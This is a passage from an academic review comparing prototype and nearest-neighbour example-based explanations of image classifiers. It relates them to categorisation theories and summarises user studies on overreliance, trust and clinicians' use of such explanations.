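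The study included no learners, so it shows what people think is a good example, not what teaches well. It also had only 24 participants, who did not have to distinguish the category from a rival one. Still, the results raise a problem for nearest-neighbour explanations. A reader who sees three examples may assume that they show the range of the class, as a helpful teacher's examples would. But three nearest neighbours are all close to the new item, so she may conclude that the class is much narrower than it is.

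*Is Generalization General?* contrasts two accounts of what happens when people see more examples of a category. In the generalised context model (GCM), each added example contributes similarity, so people should accept a wider range of new items. With c = 1, item 4 has a similarity of 0.37 to a single example at 3, and a total similarity of 0.55 to examples at 1, 2 and 3. In the Bayesian theory of Tenenbaum and Griffiths, people ask which category would have produced these examples. Suppose a category is either 3 units wide, which leaves out item 4, or 6 units wide, which includes it, and both widths seem equally likely at first. If examples come at random from the whole category, each one is twice as probable under the narrow version. The chance that item 4 belongs is then 33% after one example and 11% after three.

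Experiments have produced both patterns. Hendrickson and colleagues made the tasks as alike as possible, still found a difference, and concluded that generalising from one category is a different problem from generalising from two. If that is right, a reader who sees cases only from the predicted class may draw different conclusions from one who also sees cases from a rival class. A designer would then need a different model of the reader for each display.

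## What studies with users have found

The simulated readers in the previous section accepted a label when the examples they saw resembled the new item. Researchers have also tested real readers, but have measured several different outcomes, and examples that improve one can make another worse.

### What researchers measure

Suppose a program labels a photograph "granite" and shows three training photographs to explain why. The table lists five outcomes a researcher could measure.

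| Outcome | What the reader does | Do theories of categorisation predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Guesses the program's label from the examples | Yes, if she assumes that the program goes by similarity |
| Deciding correctly | Says what the rock is | Yes |
| Spotting errors | Says whether "granite" is wrong | Yes, from how she would label the rock herself |
| Trust | Rates how far she trusts the program | No |
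| Preference | Says which explanation or program she would rather have | No |

Prototype and exemplar theories predict only which label a person chooses, not whether they like an explanation or find it persuasive. Poché and colleagues report that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but this is a doubtful advantage because users can find a wrong label convincing too.

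According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, overreliance usually means accepting a wrong output. The term also covers leaving a decision to an AI system when this is inappropriate. To detect overreliance, researchers have to count separately how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones, because overall accuracy combines the two. If a program is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every label is also right 90% of the time but never catches a mistake.

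Trust is hard to compare between studies because researchers ask about it in different ways. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the wordings. One questionnaire asks "Do you trust the AI assistance?", while another contains the leading statement "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". People's ratings can also differ from what they do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues reporting that clinicians may say they doubt an AI system's advice but rely on it anyway.

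### Typical examples against nearest neighbours

Ford and Keane (2025) made the closest direct comparison of the two kinds of example in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. They recruited 98 native English speakers online and asked them to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. After seeing an overview of the digits, participants judged 36 readings, half of them wrong, each shown with three training examples from the class the network had predicted. One group saw the nearest neighbours that a twin system retrieved, and the other saw examples close to the class prototype.

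The prototype here was a kind of average. For each digit, Ford and Keane took the median of every pixel over all the training pictures of that digit. They then gave each training picture N a loss that measures how far it is from this median picture P:

loss(N) = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Each mask Mᵢ is 1 for the pixels of one important region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel. With a single mask, a picture that differs from the median by 3 in an important pixel and by 5 in an unimportant one has a loss of 9, because only the important pixel counts. The three pictures with the lowest loss served as the explanation. They were real cases, but they were closer to the average than the nearest neighbours were (4.14 against 5.55 in pixel distance) and further from the new picture (6.87 against 4.92).

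| | Nearest neighbours | Examples near the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| How correct wrong labels seemed (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| How correct right labels seemed (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of readings judged accurately | 65% | 70% |
| Share of readings misjudged | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per reading | 15.68 | 12.93 |

Typical examples made people more suspicious of wrong labels but not of right ones. The difference for wrong labels is moderate, at about 0.6 of the standard deviation between participants. The gain in accuracy is about two more correct readings out of 36.

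The groups did not differ reliably in their trust in the system or their satisfaction with it. They also found the explanations about equally helpful, and both groups found them more helpful for right labels (4.33 to 4.42) than for wrong ones (3.11 to 3.27), although the choice of examples made the most difference for wrong labels. Comparing the methods only by these ratings would have missed that effect. Ford and Keane think it may be a good thing that accuracy rose but trust did not, since the participants could not read the script.

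We would expect this result if readers judge by similarity. The nearest neighbours of a misread digit are the members of the wrong class that look most like it, so they support the mistake. The simulated reader who adds 0.1 to the evidence for each category behaves the same way. If a system labels an item at 8.5 an A when it is a B, she accepts the label 76% of the time after seeing the nearest A, at 10, and 51% after seeing the more typical A, at 3. For a correctly labelled item at 2.5, she accepts the label 88% of the time with either example. But for an unusual, correctly labelled item, such as one at 10.5, the typical example lowers her acceptance from 88% to 50%. Ford and Keane found no such drop. However, their digits were clean and centred, and an average over all the right labels could hide a drop limited to odd-looking digits.

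This result is not evidence that people store prototypes. Every participant saw individual cases, and typical cases would also have been less likely to mislead someone who compared the new digit with each case separately.

We also can't be sure that typicality made the difference. The examples near the prototype were also less like the new picture, and almost any example that looks less like a misread digit should make the wrong label less believable. A third group with randomly chosen members of the predicted class would have helped to separate the two explanations. The masks complicate the result further because they came from two methods that estimate which regions of a picture matter to the network, so the examples that did better were typical only in those regions. The method for choosing nearest neighbours also used the network's weights, but differently.

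The loss formula does not include the new picture. The new picture affects which examples are shown through the predicted label and, if the program ranks only a shortlist of neighbours, through that shortlist. Ford and Keane write at one point that the program ranks every training picture in the class. If so, people saw the same three pictures whenever the network gave the same label, and some of the time they saved could have come from recognising those pictures.

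### Examples of other classes and unusual cases

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that compared similar kinds of example but asked people how they felt about the program. It tested 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a program tries to recognise it. When the program failed, some users saw examples of the thing they had meant to draw, and others saw the drawings that most resembled their own. Those who saw examples of what they had meant to draw felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable. The closest matches did not always improve people's opinion of the program, possibly because they exposed its limitations.

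Cai and colleagues measured how well users felt they understood the program, which may not match how well they actually understood it. It is also unclear whether a program should seem more capable just after it has failed. The closest matches may have been the more informative explanation, since they could show which other drawings the program had confused with the user's.

Some researchers have argued for examples that are neither typical nor nearest. Ford and Keane cite a 2004 finding by Doyle and colleagues that cases near the boundary between classes often tell people more than the nearest cases do. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's method combines prototypes with criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. They concluded from a pilot study that the combination helps people understand and reason about data. A pilot study can justify testing criticisms further, but it is weak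 evidence for how much they help, and it does not show whether they would help someone catch a program's mistakes.

Explanations can also include examples from classes the network did not choose. *PCNN* (2023) describes a method that takes the classes a network rates most probable for a picture and shows the nearest training picture from each. If those classes are five species of bird, the reader sees one bird of each, whereas an ordinary nearest-neighbour explanation would show five birds of the predicted species. People who saw examples from several classes were almost ten percentage points more accurate at telling correct labels from incorrect ones than people who saw only the predicted class.

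Exemplar theory predicts a large gain of this kind. When the simulated reader sees the B at 8 as well as the A at 10, she can compare item 8.5 with both, and her acceptance of the wrong label falls from 76% to 31%. But showing rivals also reveals which other labels were candidates for the network's answer, and that information alone may help her.

Examples have compared well with other forms of explanation when people knew something about the subject. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance and did not improve decisions. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and the AI system together outperform either alone. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe the study's two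 tasks, one using tables of data about people and the other using short biographies. In both, examples were the only form of explanation that improved overall performance. Most adults have some idea of what kind of person has a given income or job, so they can judge whether an example is a fair comparison.

### Accepting wrong labels

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, asked lay people to accept or reject a program's labels for unfamiliar birds. About 60 people tested each kind of explanation, and half of the labels were wrong. Everyone saw the program's confidence and six representative pictures of the species it had named. Some people also saw up to five nearest neighbours from that species. Others saw neighbours with boxes marking the five patches the program had matched with the new picture.

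The table shows how often people accepted labels. The share of correct labels accepted with nearest neighbours is calculated from the reported accuracies. The last column applies the same acceptance rates to a program that is wrong 10% of the time.

| What people saw besides the label | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Accuracy, half the labels wrong | Accuracy, a tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
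| No explanation | 90% | 59% | 65.5% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96% | 67% | 64.8% | 90% |
| Neighbours with matching patches marked | 86% | 47% | 69.7% | 83% |

Nearest neighbours made people more likely to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong, and no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that this is because the neighbours resemble the new picture overall even when the label is wrong. They also found that the nearest neighbours were less varied than the examples their own methods selected. The experiment fits Ford and Keane's result, since people given no explanation had already seen representative pictures of the species, and those also shown nearest neighbours did no better.

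Marking the patches with boxes helped. Another group saw the same neighbours without boxes and was right 65.7% of the time, four percentage points less than the group with boxes. In terms of the categorisation models, the boxes direct readers' attention to the parts that the program compared, so that readers compare them too.

The last column shows why overall accuracy can mislead. For a program that is right 90% of the time, nearest neighbours would give the highest accuracy, but only because people shown them accept nearly every label, and someone who accepted every label would also score 90%. The best explanation therefore depends on how often the program errs and how much worse it is to accept a wrong label than to reject a right one.

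The groups also judged different pictures, because each kind of explanation came from a different classifier with its own mistakes. An earlier study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), avoided this problem by explaining a single classifier in several ways. It found that heat maps of the important regions helped people no more than nearest training examples did. For dog breeds, the maps made people and the program together less accurate than the program alone. According to Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, nearest neighbours were better than no explanation in the earlier study. The evidence that neighbours cause overreliance is therefore mixed, and it is clearest for the unfamiliar birds.

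Systems that explain by parts of images have had similar difficulties. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, people saw a network's prediction and its explanation, without the name of the species, and decided whether the prediction was right. The researchers tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges prototype parts in a decision tree) and Grad-CAM (which draws a heat map). Borycki and colleagues later asked 60 people a similar question about their own method, EPIC, and compared the answers with earlier results for other methods. The table shows how often people accepted predictions about birds.

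| Method | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |
| InfoDisent | 81% | 57% |
| EPIC | 61% | 71% |

People shown EPIC's explanations accepted wrong predictions about birds more often than right ones. They did a little better on ImageNet, whose pictures include familiar objects, accepting 64% of right predictions and 55% of wrong ones. EPIC picks the image channels that contributed most to the predicted class, so it selects evidence for the prediction even when it is wrong. These results are only loosely comparable with the figures for ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM, which come from Kim, Meister and colleagues, who recruited different people and displayed the explanations differently. Neither study had a group without explanations, so we cannot tell whether explanations made people accept more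 wrong predictions.

Kim, Meister and colleagues used a harder task to reduce people's tendency to go along with whatever they see. Participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right. On pictures that the network had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, and 71.2% with the heat maps, which show no examples.

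One reason may be that the networks' similarity scores don't match how alike things look to people. Participants rated how alike the matched patches looked, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. For ProtoPNet the rank correlations were negative (−0.25 and −0.52), though not reliably different from zero. Nauta and colleagues had shown this mismatch with selected prototypes, and it also appears in the judgements of ordinary users. Microsoft's design guidance for explanations by example lists similarity that means nothing to users as a common pitfall.

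*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these tests for hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by class, which is not how such networks reach their answers. It also objects that people answer unreliably when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale. The criticism about the network's reasoning is fair, but Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the displays after pilot studies, and a ProtoPNet explanation with every score, weight and heat map would probably have been too much for their participants.

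The participants still liked having explanations. Averaged over the study's four methods, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. They were willing to give up the most accuracy for high-risk uses, even though the explanations had not reliably helped them. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they saw how they had done.

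Borycki and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a network's output. Participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-rated classes and said which one it had chosen. With EPIC they were right 57% of the time on ImageNet and 55% on birds; guessing would give 50% on both. For their later method, ProDG, Borycki and colleagues report 73% on ImageNet and compare it with EPIC's 57%. But participants in the ProDG study had a different task, choosing between an explanation that started from strongly activated classes and one that started from random classes. A random class is easier to rule out than the network's second choice, so the difference doesn't show that ProDG explains better. In the rest of that study, participants gave ratings and preferences and were not tested on whether they could spot wrong predictions.

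### Doctors and other experts

Most participants in these studies knew little about the categories. Experts might gain more from examples because they know what to look for. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) cites the argument that medical training consists largely of evaluating cases, so doctors readily understand case-based explanations. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) similarly argues that prototypes make sense to clinicians, who often recall typical cases when making a judgement.

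There is little evidence that prototype explanations help users. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, found only two studies that had tested the explanations with people, and one of these had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with the predictions of a network based on ProtoPNet, and then with its explanations as well. The explanations made them more confident but did not significantly change their trust in the network or their reliance on it, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the rise in confidence is still a concern because the estimates did not clearly improve.

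*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which one radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations for medical images of masses. She found the explanations sufficiently satisfying for half of the masses the network had classified as benign, and convincing for 89% of those it had classified as malignant. These ratings from one person do not show whether the explanations would have improved her diagnoses.

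*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises a larger comparison by Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI system's advice, with feature-based explanations of the particular image than with prototype-based explanations of the system in general. Because the explanations differed in both scope and content, the study is a poor guide to choosing between kinds of example. Radiologists may simply need to know about the patient in front of them, in which case the most similar past cases could have helped as much as the features did.

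Doctors seem to benefit less from explanations as they gain experience. Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians benefited most, and that experts did not benefit significantly. Exemplar theory suggests that this is because one more example changes a person's judgment less when she already remembers many. In the running example, a simulated novice who remembers no examples gives item 8.5 the wrong label "A" with a probability of 50%, which rises to 76% after she sees the A at 10 as an explanation. For an expert who remembers every member of both categories, the same explanation raises the probability from 20% to 33%. If she has already met every member ten times, it rises only from 20% to 22%. An expert's memories protect her against misleading examples, but they also make good examples less useful to her.

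Experts may also use explanations differently than novices do. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians, the senior clinicians checked the system's reasoning much more actively than the junior ones. The clinicians became more confident, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. The pattern resembles that of the ultrasound study, but the system's explanations included feature importance, so the result may not carry over to example-based explanations.

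Lay people are experts on everyday objects, and the result changed in Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's second experiment, which used ImageNet. People without an explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, and those with nearest neighbours the least, at 75.8%. Marking the matched patches did not reliably help either. Someone who knows what a toaster looks like can check the label "toaster" from memory, so five pictures of toasters can hardly improve her judgement and may distract her. As in the bird experiment, though, each group judged a different classifier's answers, so some of the difference could come from the mistakes that people had to catch.

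### Fitting the theories to readers

None of these experiments compared how well prototype and exemplar theory describe readers. Yang and colleagues fitted a similarity-based model to people's guesses about a network, but their explanations were heat maps. To do the same for examples, a researcher would need a display for which the two theories predict different answers. They predict the same answers when the display has one example per class. A display with a typical A, an exceptional A and a typical B would work, as the simulated readers' answers for item 10.5 showed.

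The researcher would also need to know how alike the pictures look to the reader. The network's distances already exist for every picture but could be badly misleading, since people's ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores. A model fitted to those distances might fail because the theory is false or because the distances don't match the similarities people see. Similarity ratings from other people would be safer, though they take a great many judgements to collect. For experts, the researcher would also have to estimate which cases they remember, a difficulty shared by the studies of familiar photographs.

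Few studies go this far, partly because of cost, and Kenny and colleagues explore a cheaper way to compare explanations. They gave 14 AI models versions of five published experiments and checked whether the explanations ranked in the same order for the models as they had for people. One experiment was the income task from Chen, Liao and colleagues, in which the models worked without advice, with advice and the important features, or with advice and two nearest neighbours. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human one, and for eight of them the margin of error excluded zero. This is limited evidence of agreement, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of these correlate positively with the human one.

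The models were most reliable when the explanations were of very different kinds and had produced large differences between people. Nearest neighbours and typical cases are both sets of pictures from the same class, and in Ford and Keane's experiment they changed people's accuracy by five percentage points. Simulated participants are therefore least likely to be reliable for choosing between these two kinds of example.
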